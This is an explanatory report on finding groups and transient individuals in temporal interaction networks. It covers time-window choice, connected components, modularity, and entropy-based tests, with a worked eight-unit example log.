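# Transient Individuals and Changing Boundaries in Networks of Interacting Agents

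## Interaction records, groups and individuals

A transient individual is a set of interacting parts that acts as one thing for only part of the time it is observed, or whose members change while it lasts. Flames, crowds, work teams and clusters of coordinated online accounts are possible examples. Network science has methods for finding groups in a record of who interacted with whom and when. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, offers tests of whether a group's present state helps to predict its future. The record might come from sensors in a building or from AI model instances that message each other. In either case, an analyst wants to know how many groups there are, whether a later group is the same as an earlier one, and whether any of them behaves as a single individual.

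### Where a fixed list of members fails

Some groups can't be described by a fixed list of members, because their members change while the group persists. A flame moving along a fuse is an example. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) simulates a fuse as a row of fuel particles. Ahead of the burning front, fuel and oxidiser are plentiful. Inside it the fuel drops quickly to zero and gives off heat, and behind it the fuel is gone. The front travels while the particles stay where they are. If an observer lists the particles burning at one moment, all of them soon burn out, and the flame is by then among particles that are not on the list. A list of every particle in the fuse doesn't identify the flame either, since it stays the same whether the flame is alight or out. Beck and Ramstead add that a definition requiring fixed parts is also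 too permissive, because it counts any arbitrary stretch of fuse as a thing. Their method lets each particle change its label over time and uses a Markov blanket as the boundary, which means that inside and outside are statistically independent given the boundary's state.

Meetings pose a milder version of the problem. In *Fundamental structures of dynamic social networks*, Sekara, Stopczynski and Lehmann (2015) used Bluetooth signals to follow about 1,000 first-year students at a European university, in a data set spanning 36 months. Gatherings typically lasted a few hours. Some people stayed throughout, others came briefly, and some apparent members were strangers who happened to be within sensor range. Listing everyone who appeared therefore mixes friends with passers-by, while listing only those present at one moment leaves out anyone who arrives later.

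Unlike the flame, most gatherings kept some of their members. The researchers ranked the members of each gathering by the share of its lifetime that they attended, and looked for a gap in the ranking between regulars and the rest. They found a clear gap in 7,146 of 7,320 gatherings (97.6%). The threshold was fairly low (one standard deviation above the average gap in randomly generated rankings), but with so high a percentage there is little doubt that gatherings usually had a stable core of regulars and a changing set of other members.

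### What the record holds

A unit is anything recorded as a single actor, such as a person with a sensor, an account, a computer process or a model instance. Whether a unit is an agent in any fuller sense is one of the questions of this report. A temporal network is a set of units and the time-stamped interactions between them. Holme (2015), in *Modern temporal network theory*, calls the basic item a contact, which consists of two units and a time. Almost all the data sets he has seen are lists of contacts, with three columns if each contact has a single time and four if it has a start and an end.

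Such a list already depends on the instrument. In SocioPatterns data, a collection of face-to-face contact records, one line means only that two people were near each other during a 20-second interval, so two people who talk without a break generate a new line every 20 seconds. *Fundamental limits to identifying node and tie memory in temporal networks* (2026) points out that a model treating each line as a separate event would detect a 20-second rhythm with no social meaning. The paper therefore merges successive lines for the same pair into one contact when they are at most 60 seconds apart, which removes the length of the conversation from the data.

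In *Community Discovery in Dynamic Networks*, Rossetti and Cazabet (2017) also distinguish interactions, such as e-mails and phone calls, from longer-lasting relations, such as friendship. A network of relations has a definite state at any moment, but an analyst has to combine interactions over a period of time to get a stable network.

A small invented log of interactions is enough to show most of the difficulties. Eight units, A to H, exchange messages over 12 minutes.

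| Pair | Minutes with an exchange | Number of contacts |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | every minute, 1 to 12 | 12 |
| C and D | every minute, 1 to 12 | 12 |
| E and F | every minute, 1 to 12 | 12 |
| G and H | every minute, 1 to 12 | 12 |
| B and C | 2, 6, 10 | 3 |
| F and G | 4, 8, 12 | 3 |
| D and E | 7 | 1 |

The raw contact list has 55 lines, each with two letters and a minute. No other pair exchanges a message, and nothing in the list marks where one group ends and another begins.

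### Windows and snapshots

A time window is a stretch of time whose interactions the analyst pools. Those interactions form a network called a snapshot. A snapshot can record only whether each pair had contact, or it can weight each link, for instance by the number of contacts. In a snapshot of minutes 1 to 4, the link between A and B has weight 4 and the link between B and C has weight 1.

The stride is the time between the starts of two consecutive windows. If the stride equals the window length, the windows sit side by side. If it is shorter, they overlap. *Universal time scales linking topology and dynamics in temporal networks* (2026) puts the relation in a formula. With window length η and fractional overlap ν, the stride is

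ω = η(1 − ν).

Four-minute windows with no overlap cover minutes 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12 of the example log. If each window overlaps the previous one by half, the stride falls to two minutes and there are five windows: 1–4, 3–6, 5–8, 7–10 and 9–12.

In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou et al. (2026) study the detection of coordinated accounts and note that side-by-side windows can miss two actions that are close in time but fall on opposite sides of a boundary. Here, the contact between F and G at minute 4 and the contact between B and C at minute 6 are two minutes apart. The side-by-side windows separate them, while the overlapping window of minutes 3–6 includes both.

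If the time window is short enough, each snapshot holds at most one event per pair of units, while a window that covers the whole record gives a single static network linking any two units that ever interacted. Koovely (2025), in *Generating temporal networks with the Ascona model*, describes the choice of window length as a compromise, because a window has to be long enough to capture some structure, but the timing of the interactions inside it is lost when they are merged. He adds that more than one window length may be relevant to the same data.

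### Groups

A group is a set of units that some detection method puts together. Network scientists usually call it a community, but they have no single definition of the term. Rossetti and Cazabet call community detection ill-posed, since the same network can be divided in several ways that each capture something real.

The simplest method is to take connected components. A component consists of any starting unit in a snapshot, every unit linked to it, every unit linked to one of those, and so on until no new ones turn up. The process is repeated from a leftover unit until none remain. Two units in the same component need not have exchanged anything directly. If P is linked to Q and Q is linked to R, all three belong together. A single stray contact can therefore join two large sets that are otherwise unconnected.

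Connected components identify groups well when the time windows are short enough. Sekara and colleagues used five-minute windows, in which a person could belong to only one gathering, and treated each component as a gathering. In hourly and daily snapshots of the same students, the groups merged because people who had been in several places linked them.

Whichever type of component is chosen, a snapshot also loses the order of contacts. In an ordinary network, a chain of links connects everyone along it. Holme stresses that this need not hold when the timing of contacts matters. Suppose news can cross only one contact per minute in the example log. News that starts with H at minute 1 can reach G at once, F at minute 4, E at 5, D at 7, C at 8, B at 10 and A at 11. News that starts with H at minute 5 gets as far as E by minute 9 and then stops, because D and E have already had their only exchange.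 A snapshot that holds all these links does not distinguish the two cases, so a component is evidence that a chain of links exists within the window, but only weak evidence that anything could have travelled along it.

Groups also form, grow, shrink, merge, split or dissolve from one window to the next. Each such change is a group event. Some researchers add resurgence, in which a group disappears and later returns.

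### Entropy and shared information

Tests of individuality work on states. The state of a unit or a group is whatever the analyst measures about it at a given moment, for example whether it is active, or what it last sent. The basic quantity is entropy, which measures uncertainty about a state:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of state x. A fair coin has two outcomes of probability one half, so its entropy is 1 bit, the value of one yes/no question. A coin that always lands heads has entropy 0. Varley (2023), in *Information Theory for Complex Systems Scientists*, gives dice as a further example. A fair die has an entropy of about 2.59 bits. A loaded one that shows a two in two thirds of rolls has only about 1.7, because a gambler who knows about the loading has less left to find out.

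Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one state reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y),

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two taken as a pair. Let X be a fair coin and let Y always copy it. Each has 1 bit of entropy, and so does the pair, since there are still only two possible outcomes. The mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If Y is a separate fair coin, the pair has 2 bits of entropy and the mutual information is 0.

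Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the mutual information between X and Y for an observer who already knows a third state Z. It can be smaller or larger than the unconditional value, as *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008) emphasises, and both cases can be produced with fair coins.

| Arrangement | I(X;Y) | I(X;Y given Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Y copies X; Z is a separate coin | 1 bit | 1 bit |
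| X and Y both copy Z | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| X and Y are separate coins; Z records whether they differ | 0 bits | 1 bit |

When X and Y both copy Z, they look connected although neither affects the other. Varley calls this a common driver effect, and conditioning on Z removes the apparent connection. The last row shows synergy, where neither Y nor Z alone gives any information about X, but together they determine it.

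When the two states that a measure compares come from different times, the interval between them is the lag. It is distinct from stride, which is the interval between windows. In the example log, the choice of lag makes a large difference. B and C are in contact in 3 minutes out of 12, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the same holds for F and G. The mutual information between the two pairs in the same minute is only 0.12 bits, because knowing that their contacts never coincide removes little of the uncertainty. If B and C are instead compared with F and G two minutes later, over the ten minutes for which that is possible, the mutual information rises to 0.88 bits. This is the full entropy of either pair over those minutes, because every contact between B and C precedes a contact between F and G by exactly two minutes.

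B and C never exchange messages with F or G, yet the two pairs have mutual information because both follow a four-minute cycle. It falls to 0 for an observer who knows the position in the cycle. A and B exchange messages constantly, but if the only recorded states are "active" and "idle", both are always active, so their entropy and mutual information are 0. Frequent contact and mutual information can therefore each occur without the other, and a log of contacts may need a second record, of message contents or internal states, before any information test can begin.

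### From a group to an individual

An individual is a group that also passes a stated test of acting as one thing through time. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) contrast individuals with network modules, which are usually derived from a static structure. In their account, an individual must also carry information from its past into its future. They measure this by how well its present state predicts its next one and how much the environment adds to that prediction. They treat individuals as processes rather than fixed objects, so a group can change members and still qualify. Individuality also comes in degrees, and individuals can nest, as cells do within a body.

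Sekara and colleagues ran a simpler test of the same kind on the student data. They took groups of three who met repeatedly and measured how often, once two members were together, the third arrived within an hour. They used a month of data that had not been used to find the groups, and only weekends, evenings and nights, so that the teaching timetable would not produce the result. The third member arrived in close to half of cases, compared with below 10% for sets of three drawn from links in a single day's pooled network. So some groups behave as units in a way that links alone would not guarantee. However, the test does not exclude a common cause, since three people who all go to the same bar on Fridays would pass it even if none of them waited for the others.

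Time scale matters here as well as in the grouping. Krakauer and colleagues warn that the regularities their measures rely on are unlikely to appear over very short or very long intervals, and they doubt that anyone can know the right interval in advance.

### The order of the work

The log has 48 contacts within four busy pairs and 7 between pairs. The number of groups that A to H form depends on how the analyst interprets those 7.

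The analyst first chooses a window and a stride and pools the log into snapshots. The analyst then groups the units in each snapshot by a stated method and matches the groups in one window to those in the next, so that each group has a history of events. Rossetti and Cazabet describe this pairing of identification and matching as a standard approach. It yields groups that persist, but these are not necessarily individuals, so the next step is to test each candidate at a stated lag. To check the results, the analyst repeats the whole analysis over a range of window lengths (a window sweep) and compares the counts. The analyst then reports the count with the window, stride, lag and methods that produced it.

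## Choosing the length, stride and starting point of the time window

To pool a log, an analyst sets the length of each window, the stride between consecutive windows and the start time of the first window. The analyst can also require a minimum number of contacts before a pair counts as linked. In the example log, the length has the largest effect on the number of groups. Stride and starting point mainly change when a group event seems to happen and how long it seems to last.

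### The example log at several window lengths

Besides the four pairs that exchange messages every minute, the log has occasional contacts between B and C and between F and G, and a single contact between D and E at minute 7. The counts below use connected components as groups and side-by-side windows, the first starting at minute 1.

| Window length | Groups in each window, in order | Mean |
|---|---|---|
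| 1 minute | 4, 3, 4, 3, 4, 3, 3, 3, 4, 3, 4, 3 | 3.4 |
| 2 minutes | 3, 3, 3, 2, 3, 3 | 2.8 |
| 3 minutes | 3, 2, 2, 2 | 2.3 |
| 4 minutes | 2, 1, 2 | 1.7 |
| 6 minutes | 2, 1 | 1.5 |
| 12 minutes | 1 | 1 |

One-minute windows give four groups, or three when one of the occasional links is active. The mean number of groups is 41/12, which isn't the number at any moment. Every four-minute window contains one B–C contact and one F–G contact, so A to D form one group and E to H another. In the middle window, a single message between D and E joins these two groups. In a 12-minute window, the same message puts all eight units in one group.

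If a link requires at least two messages, the 12-minute window gives two groups, because D and E exchange only one. The same rule gives four groups in every four-minute window, because B–C and F–G have only one message per window and drop out too. A minimum count is in effect a minimum rate, so lengthening the window without changing the minimum also changes what counts as a link.

The starting point matters even if the length stays the same. Four-minute windows that start at minute 3 contain two groups in minutes 3–6 and one in minutes 7–10. The apparent merger has moved from minutes 5–8 to minutes 7–10, although the log is the same. If an analyst keeps the leftover minutes 1–2 and 11–12 as short windows, each contains three groups, so the single group appears to split in minutes 11–12 although no split took place.

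Overlap affects how long the merger seems to last. With a stride of two minutes, the counts are 2, 2, 1, 1, 2. With a stride of one minute, there are nine windows, and four of them include minute 7, so one message looks like a merger that lasts four windows. All four depend on the same line of the log, so they are not independent observations of a merger. The mean count changes little with stride (1.7, 1.6 and 1.6 for strides of four, two and one minutes).

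Panayiotou et al. tested length and stride separately on 14 social media campaigns with known participants. They linked accounts that reposted the same post within a window, and tried lengths from 10 seconds to a day with overlaps of zero, 50% and 80%. Short windows produced groups made up mostly of campaign accounts but missed slower campaigns. Long windows mixed in ordinary users, and the average number of groups per window rose with length in almost every campaign. Overlap made little difference to accuracy or coverage, but their method combines each snapshot with the next before it looks for groups, which already reduces the boundary problem that overlap is meant to solve. Overlap might help more with a method that treats each snapshot alone.

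### Two characteristic window lengths

For records with millions of contacts, where an analyst cannot count groups by hand, *Universal time scales linking structure and dynamics in temporal networks* (de Meijere, Karsai and Iñiguez, 2026) identifies two window lengths that can be estimated from simple statistics. At the switching length, η₁, links turn on and off most often from one window to the next. Above the connection length, η₂, a single component contains a substantial share of all units.

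Both depend on the chance that a pair which interacts at some point in the record has no contact during a given window. Let τ be the waiting time between two consecutive contacts of the same pair, ⟨τ⟩ its mean, and S(τ) the chance that a wait is longer than τ. For a window of length η, the chance of no contact is

E₀(η) = (1/⟨τ⟩) ∫ S(τ) dτ, integrated from η to infinity.

A link turns on when a pair has no contact in one window and at least one in the next. For side-by-side windows, the paper approximates the chance of this as E₀(1 − E₀). A number multiplied by one minus itself is largest at one half, so the switching length satisfies

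E₀(η₁) = 1/2.

The connection length also depends on how many partners units have. Let k be the number of different partners that a unit has over the whole record. The condition is

1 − E₀(η₂) = ⟨k⟩ / (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩),

where ⟨k⟩ and ⟨k²⟩ are the averages of k and its square. To see why, follow a link to the unit at its far end. That unit has on average (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩ other partners, and each of those links is active in the window with probability 1 − E₀. If the product of the two is below 1, the chain of units soon dies out. Above 1, it can keep growing through the network.

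Suppose waits are exponential with a mean of 10 minutes, so a contact is equally likely in the next minute no matter how long ago the last one was. Then S(τ) = e^(−τ/10), and the integral gives E₀(η) = e^(−η/10). Setting this to one half gives η₁ = 10 ln 2, or about 6.9 minutes. Suppose also that the number of partners follows a Poisson distribution with mean 4. Its variance is also 4, so ⟨k²⟩ = 16 + 4 = 20, and the right-hand side of the second condition is 4/16 = 1/4. This requires e^(−η/10) = 3/4, so η₂ = 10 ln(4/3), or about 2.9 minutes.

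| Window | Chance that a pair has contact | Chance that its link turns on in the next window | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.10 | 0.09 | a unit's component averages 1.6 members |
| 2 minutes | 0.18 | 0.15 | a unit's component averages 3.6 members |
| 2.9 minutes | 0.25 | 0.19 | a large component begins to form |
| 6.9 minutes | 0.50 | 0.25 | one component holds about 80% of units |
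| 20 minutes | 0.86 | 0.12 | one component holds about 96% of units |

Neither of the time scales that De Meijere and colleagues call optimal is optimal for finding groups. At 6.9 minutes the links are most changeable, and using connected components would produce one enormous group and some fragments. An analyst who uses components has to keep the window shorter than the connection length. For longer windows, the analyst needs a method that can find groups inside a large component.

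In this example, the switching length rises from 6.9 minutes without overlap to 8.1 with half overlap, and approaches 10 as the overlap becomes complete. The connection length stays at 2.9 minutes because it concerns each window separately.

Uneven timing has a much larger effect. Many real interactions are bursty, with several contacts close together and then a long silence. If 90% of waits average 1 minute and 10% average 91 minutes, the overall mean is still 10 minutes, but the connection length rises to about 18 minutes and the switching length to about 55. (The switching formula is exact only for exponential waits; a direct calculation for this mixture gives 63.) The average wait alone is therefore a poor guide to window length. Large differences in the number of partners shorten the connection length, because a few units with very many partners can hold a large component together even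 in short windows.

In 37 of the 39 data sets that the paper examines, the connection length is no longer than the switching length. The data sets include e-mails, Wikipedia edits, music listening and face-to-face contact, over periods from 8.5 hours to 16.3 years. The share stays between 92% and 95% when whole families of similar data sets are left out. But for this comparison the researchers calculated both lengths from their formulas, using each data set's waiting times and partner numbers, rather than observing large components form. They also dropped pairs with fewer than ten contacts, and some of those pairs may be the links that join groups.

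The model behind the formulas assumes that pairs interact independently and that the network has no groups, which is an awkward assumption when the aim is to find groups. If contacts concentrate inside tight clusters, many links join units that are already connected, and a large component should take longer to appear than the formula predicts. The small example log reverses the usual order. Links turn on most often with two-minute windows (six times over five transitions), but only a window of three minutes or more can contain all eight units in one component, as minutes 6–8 do.

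### Using a known rhythm

Some systems repeat with a period that the analyst knows beforehand. The links between satellites in low orbit repeat about once per orbit, so *Computing All-Pairs Shortest Communication Time Paths for Periodically Varying Satellite Networks* (2026) uses a window of one 96-minute orbit. The length of the snapshots within that window still has to be chosen. The study tries snapshots of 5, 10 and 20 seconds, which give 1,152, 576 and 288 snapshots per orbit, and checks that they are short enough to catch brief links but not so short that the extra snapshots leave message routes unchanged.

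The purpose of the analysis can also determine the window's length. *Inference of dynamic hypergraph representations in temporal interaction data* (Kirkley, 2023) gives the example of an epidemiologist who wants to know which people might have infected each other by visiting the same place. A window of about a day suits that question, regardless of any other rhythms in the data.

When the rhythm is unknown, an analyst can look for one in the record. *Detecting periodic time scales in temporal networks* (2023) measures how much successive stretches of a network differ, then searches the resulting series for periodic changes in link density and group structure. Clauset and Eagle tried a similar idea earlier in *Persistence and periodicity in a dynamic proximity network* (2012), first presented at a 2007 workshop. They used a month of data from 66 people in one building at the Massachusetts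 Institute of Technology, whose phones scanned for nearby Bluetooth devices every five minutes. The number of partners per person and the density of triangles both had peaks at about one, two and three cycles per day. Clauset and Eagle took half of the shortest period, 4.08 hours, as the natural window. Halving makes sense as a sampling rule because a series needs at least two samples per cycle to show the cycle.

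A four-hour window can follow the working day, but it is far too long for individual meetings, which lasted 23 minutes on average in the same data. Sekara and colleagues used five-minute windows for gatherings, where the aim is to capture who is in the room rather than a daily rhythm. Clauset and Eagle also found that the average number of partners and the density of triangles grew almost steadily with window length. Their figure of 2.24 partners per person at the natural length therefore applies only to four-hour windows, and comparing it with a figure from another network is fair only if the windows are suitably matched.

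### Choosing by similarity between consecutive windows

If the aim is to follow groups over time, consecutive snapshots should resemble each other. A common measure is the number of links that two snapshots share, divided by the number of links that appear in either:

J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|,

where E₁ and E₂ are the two sets of links. It is 1 for identical snapshots and 0 for snapshots with no link in common.

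Krings, Karsai and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of time window size and placement*, applied this measure to six months of Belgian mobile phone records covering 2.1 million customers and over 170 million calls. Consecutive windows were most similar when they were about 30 days long. With shorter windows, many regular contacts had no call in one of the two windows, while longer windows included more and more one-off calls, such as a call to a dentist or about a used car.

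Thirty days is the best window length for one question about these calls, but other questions need other lengths. When Krings and colleagues lengthened a single window from the start of the record, the tendency of two people with a common contact to call each other peaked at 9 days. The window included 90% of the customers in the final network after about 30 days, but took about 149 days to include 90% of the links, and new links were still appearing steadily at the end. They conclude that asking for the correct window length is an ill-posed question. Their results come from a single operator, though they expect other communication networks to show the same general pattern, with dense clusters appearing early and weak links later.

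The starting point of the window also mattered. At weekends, a larger share of people's calls went to close friends and relatives. Windows that began on a Sunday therefore built up a large component more slowly than windows with the same calls in shuffled order, while those that began on a weekday built one up faster. This is some evidence that contacts inside clusters delay the large component, an effect that the model without groups would miss. Around Christmas, one-week and two-week snapshots became clearly less similar to the snapshots next to them, which an analyst who didn't know the date might mistake for a reorganisation of the groups.

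Chiappori and Cazabet (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Snapshot Graphs for the Analysis of Temporal Networks*, show that longer windows can make snapshots less stable. They measured stability by averaging J over all consecutive pairs of snapshots, giving more weight to pairs in which the smaller snapshot had more links. In face-to-face data from a high school, with over 300 people and a resolution of 20 seconds, stability was highest for the shortest windows and lowest at intermediate lengths. It was always below 50%, and was around 25% at the longer lengths where the snapshots began to look like ordinary networks. Data from about 700 students in Copenhagen gave similar results.

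The phone and school results probably differ because they come from different kinds of contact. A conversation that lasts several minutes fills many consecutive 20-second windows, so very short snapshots share most of their lasting links. Phone calls between the same two people are usually hours or days apart, so very short snapshots share almost no links. The average J in the example log dips as it does in the school data, falling from 0.78 with one-minute windows to 0.63 with two-minute windows, then rising to 0.75 with three and 0.86 with four. At two minutes, the B–C and F–G links alternate from one window to the next, so the snapshots keep changing.

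Stability must be weighed against how much the snapshots distort the log. To measure this distortion, Chiappori and Cazabet assume that a link means the pair was in contact at every moment of the window, then count the disagreements with the original log. The example log contains 55 real contacts. One-minute windows produce 0 disagreements, two-minute windows 7, four-minute windows 21 and the single 12-minute window 29. The four-minute windows therefore score best on stability but add 21 minutes of contact that did not happen.

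Removing weak links can improve stability if the analyst ranks the links over a longer window than the one used for the snapshots. Chiappori and Cazabet ranked the school links over an hour, kept the most active tenth, and then made shorter snapshots. Stability rose to about 70%, and that tenth still held around 80% of the contacts. The result could describe the real structure with the noise removed, or just the pairs that meet most often, and the researchers leave both interpretations open. In the example log, such a filter would remove every link between the four busy pairs, leaving no reason to group the pairs together.

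High similarity between consecutive snapshots can also occur when there are no distinct groups. Bauzá Mingueza, Floría and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization of interactions' persistence in time-varying networks*, measured the difference between consecutive snapshots as they lengthened the windows. The difference rose and then fell for baboons and high school pupils, only rose for domestic flights in the United States, and only fell for the Italian gun trade. The baboon snapshots eventually became identical because every animal was linked to every other, which left no groups to find. To detect this problem, the researchers shuffled the order of the snapshots. The order still carries information as long as neighbouring snapshots are more alike than shuffled ones. They stopped being more alike once a window covered about 15% of the record in the baboon data and about 30% in the school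 data.

### Change points and windows of unequal length

Groups may change at irregular intervals, so windows of equal length, though convenient, can fit them poorly. Change-point detection looks for times when the pattern of contacts shifts and puts the window boundaries there. A widely used criterion, minimum description length, selects the division that needs the fewest bits in total to describe the model and the data given the model. Adding a window lets the model fit the data more closely, so the data take fewer bits to describe, but the window's own parameters take additional bits.

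Casiraghi and Andres (2024), in *Disentangling the Timescales of a Complex System*, tested the idea on simulated contacts from two overlapping processes, one that changed every 22 time steps and one that changed every 33. The true change points are unevenly spaced, at steps 22, 33, 44, 66 and so on. Casiraghi and Andres then restricted the method to equal windows with a free starting point and tried every window length. The description length was lowest for windows of 11 steps, with further dips at 22 and 33. Eleven is the largest window length that hits every change point, but neither process changes at that interval. An analyst who kept only the best window length would have missed both real time scales, so it is worth looking at the whole curve of description length against window length.

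The method also gave plausible results on real records. In e-mails from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, the windows became shorter from about 2001 as the scandal unfolded. In 63 of 101 open-source software projects, a change point fell within a week after a core developer left, though the strength of this evidence depends on how often change points occur in the same projects at other times. Accuracy fell when there were few contacts or when activity was very uneven among units. The method is also limited for detecting groups, because the model describes each window by how active each unit is. Casiraghi and Andres expect the formation of groups to affect those activity levels, but the model would have little basis for detecting a change if units exchanged partners and stayed equally active.

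Kirkley uses the same criterion for records of people and the things they interact with, such as customers and products. Two customers belong together in a window if they bought the same product. Describing N purchases separately takes about N log₂(SDT) bits, where S, D and T are the numbers of customers, products and time steps. For 100 purchases with 10 customers, 10 products and 100 time steps, that is about 1,329 bits. Describing the purchases by window takes fewer bits if the same customers and products recur within a short period, so the method tends to place boundaries around such periods. This suits bursty records, where dividing the time equally tends to split bursts and leave other windows almost empty. On artificial data, the method recovered the hidden windows and links despite considerable noise. The analyst still has to choose a smallest time step, though Kirkley found that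 this choice had little effect.

### Methods without snapshots

Another option is to keep the exact times and make no snapshots. *Conditional Entropy of Heat Diffusion on Temporal Networks* (Koovely and Bovet, 2026) detects mergers and splits by following an imaginary walker who moves at random along whichever links are active. The walker's position becomes less certain as the walk gets longer, and the method measures the entropy of that position given the starting point. If the groups are completely separate and the walker has had time to spread, the size of the groups determines the entropy. It is 1 bit for the four separate pairs of the example log, 2 bits for two groups of four and 3 bits for one group of eight. A merger therefore causes a sudden rise in entropy, because the walker can now reach the members of both groups.

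A split gives no such signal, because it doesn't make a walker whose position is already uncertain any easier to locate. Koovely and Bovet therefore also run the record backwards, which turns a split into a merger. In one simulated network that split and later merged again, the split went undetected in both directions. Koovely and Bovet also developed a local version that restarts the walk over short stretches of time and detects such changes better. The analyst then has to choose a stretch length again, along with the walker's speed. A slow walker doesn't reveal a merger, and a fast one has already spread everywhere before the next merger happens.

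Brabant, Bonifati and Cazabet (2025), in *Discovering Communities in Continuous-Time Temporal Networks by Optimizing L-Modularity*, go further and find the groups themselves without windows, with an exact time for each unit's entry and exit. They say the method doesn't require the analyst to define a temporal resolution. But its score includes a penalty each time a unit changes group, and the analyst sets the size of that penalty, which the paper itself calls a time resolution parameter. At zero, the score favours groups that exist for a single instant, while a high penalty favours long membership. The penalty is more flexible than a window because it doesn't impose the same boundaries on every unit, but the analyst still has to decide how brief a change of group should count.

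### Signs of a bad choice

When windows are too short, most components are single units or pairs, and groups disappear and return at almost every step. When they are too long, one component contains nearly every unit, or shuffling the snapshots makes no difference. Both problems can be seen before testing for individuality.

A poorly chosen window length can also harm later analysis. *TGM* (2025), which presents a software library for machine learning on temporal networks, compares snapshot lengths by how well a model predicts future links. On Reddit data, one neural network scored 0.529 with hourly snapshots and 0.191 with weekly ones, on a scale where 1 means the true link always ranks first. Comparing predictive performance doesn't identify a universal best length either. In a separate task, predicting a property of the whole network, one model did best with weekly snapshots and another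 with daily ones.

Sometimes the distortion is harder to notice because every snapshot looks reasonable. In *Quantifying the effect of temporal resolution on time-varying networks*, Ribeiro, Perra and Baronchelli (2012) simulated random walkers who took one step per snapshot on a network of physicists linked by joint papers, with windows of 1, 10, 60 and 182 days. Walkers gathered at the most active authors when windows were long, while short windows left them spread almost evenly because they usually found no link to follow. In the paper's model of this effect, a unit ten times as active as the average holds a walker 5.5 times as often as the average unit when windows are long, and no more often than any other unit when they are very short. An analyst using such walkers to find a group's central members would get different rankings from the same record, depending on the window length.

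Ribeiro and colleagues also repeated their simulations from different starting days and used the spread of results as error bars. The same check is easy to do for groups. In the example log, four-minute windows can start at minute 1, 2, 3 or 4, and a merger appears in every case, in minutes 5–8, 6–9, 7–10 and 4–7 respectively. The only minute these four windows share is minute 7, when D and E exchanged their one message.

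## Finding groups whose membership changes

With connected components, a single message was enough to merge groups in the example log. A method that weighs the contacts inside a group against those outside gives that message less influence, but the method also needs a rule for how far a group may change from one moment to the next. Cazabet and Rossetti (2019), in *Challenges in Community Discovery on Temporal Networks*, sort methods into three families by how they handle change over time. Instant-optimal methods look for the best groups in each snapshot separately. Temporal trade-off methods accept slightly worse groups in a snapshot if these resemble the groups in the previous one. Cross-time methods search the whole record at once, so later interactions can affect which groups they find at an earlier time.

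### Each snapshot separately

Instant-optimal methods find groups in each snapshot separately, then match them between snapshots. This assumes that each snapshot contains enough contacts to identify its groups without using data from adjacent snapshots.

Many of these methods maximise modularity, which compares the contacts inside groups with the number that chance would produce:

Q = (1/2m) Σ [A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m], summed over all i and j in the same group.

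Here A_ij is the number of contacts between units i and j, k_i is the total number of contacts of unit i, and m is the total number of contacts in the snapshot. The term k_i k_j / 2m is the expected number of contacts between i and j if contacts were placed at random but every unit kept its total. Each contact has two ends, one at each unit, so for a whole group the formula reduces to the share of all contacts that lie inside the group, minus the square of the group's share of all contact ends.

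The 12-minute snapshot of the example log has 55 contacts and therefore 110 ends. If the groups are the four busy pairs, 48 of the 55 contacts lie inside groups, a share of 0.873. Two of the pairs have 27 ends and two have 28, so the share expected by chance is (27² + 28² + 28² + 27²)/110² = 0.250. The difference is 0.623.

| Division of the 12-minute snapshot | Contacts inside groups | Expected by chance | Modularity |
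|---|---|---|---|
| Eight single units | 0 | 0.126 | −0.126 |
| Four pairs | 0.873 | 0.250 | 0.623 |
| A to D, and E to H | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.482 |
| One group of eight | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Modularity therefore favours four groups in a window that has only one connected component. Both counts are valid, because a component requires only a chain of links, while modularity is based on unusually dense contact. A report of either count must state the method and the window.

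For this log, modularity is also less sensitive to window length than connected components are. In one-minute windows, the two methods give the same groups. At minute 2, for instance, merging A–B and C–D scores 0.56 and keeping them apart scores 0.54, because the one message between B and C has the same weight as the one between A and B. With windows of 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 minutes, modularity gives four groups in every window, whereas the number of components keeps falling as the windows get longer.

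This stability depends on counting contacts. If the 12-minute snapshot records only whether each pair had contact, its links form a simple chain from A to H, and the division with the highest modularity (0.378) is A–B–C, D–E and F–G–H. Dividing the network into the four busy pairs gives only 0.316. The higher-scoring division groups D with E, although they exchanged only one message, and separates C from D, although they exchanged twelve.

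Modularity also has a resolution limit, which means that two groups may merge just because the rest of the network is large. Suppose the record also contains units that exchange more than 71 messages among themselves and none with A to H. Contacts between A–B and C–D are then less likely by chance, so the three that occurred are enough to merge the two pairs. E–F and G–H merge for the same reason, so A to H now form two groups instead of four, although their own messages haven't changed.

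*Generalized L-Modularity for Community Detection Beyond Simple Temporal Networks* (Brabant, Bonifati and Cazabet, 2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to multiply the chance term by a resolution parameter γ. In the original example log, the four pairs score best when γ is between about 0.44 and 6.8. Two groups of four score best between 0.04 and 0.44, and a single group scores best below that.

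No practical algorithm can check every division of a large network. The widely used Louvain algorithm starts with each unit in its own group, then goes through the units in random order and moves each to the neighbouring group where the move raises modularity most. It then treats each group as one unit and repeats the process. Because the order is random, two runs on the same snapshot can give different groups. An analyst comparing consecutive snapshots may therefore record a split or a merger that never took place.

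In *An Ensemble Framework for Detecting Community Changes in Dynamic Networks*, La Fond, Sanders and colleagues (2017) reduce this variation by running a random clustering algorithm many times on each snapshot and keeping the most typical groups. They tested the method on a simulated network of 500 units in which one block of 100 split in two and two blocks of 50 merged. The combined result was more often correct than a single run when it grouped two units together, and it showed the split sooner.

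Repeated runs don't help when a window boundary splits a burst of contact. Mitra, Tabourier and Roth (2011), in *Intrinsically Dynamic Network Communities*, point out that groups found at nearby times can then look very different. Cazabet and Rossetti recommend instant-optimal methods when the quality of the groups at each moment matters more than their continuity. They advise against using these methods for finely time-stamped interactions, where a short snapshot may hold too little structure to analyse.

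### Penalising change from the previous snapshot

Temporal trade-off methods assume that groups usually change slowly, so a sudden difference between snapshots is more likely to be noise than a real change. Mitra and colleagues trace the approach to Chakrabarti and colleagues' work on "evolutionary clustering", which balances the quality of the groups in the current snapshot against their consistency with those in earlier snapshots.

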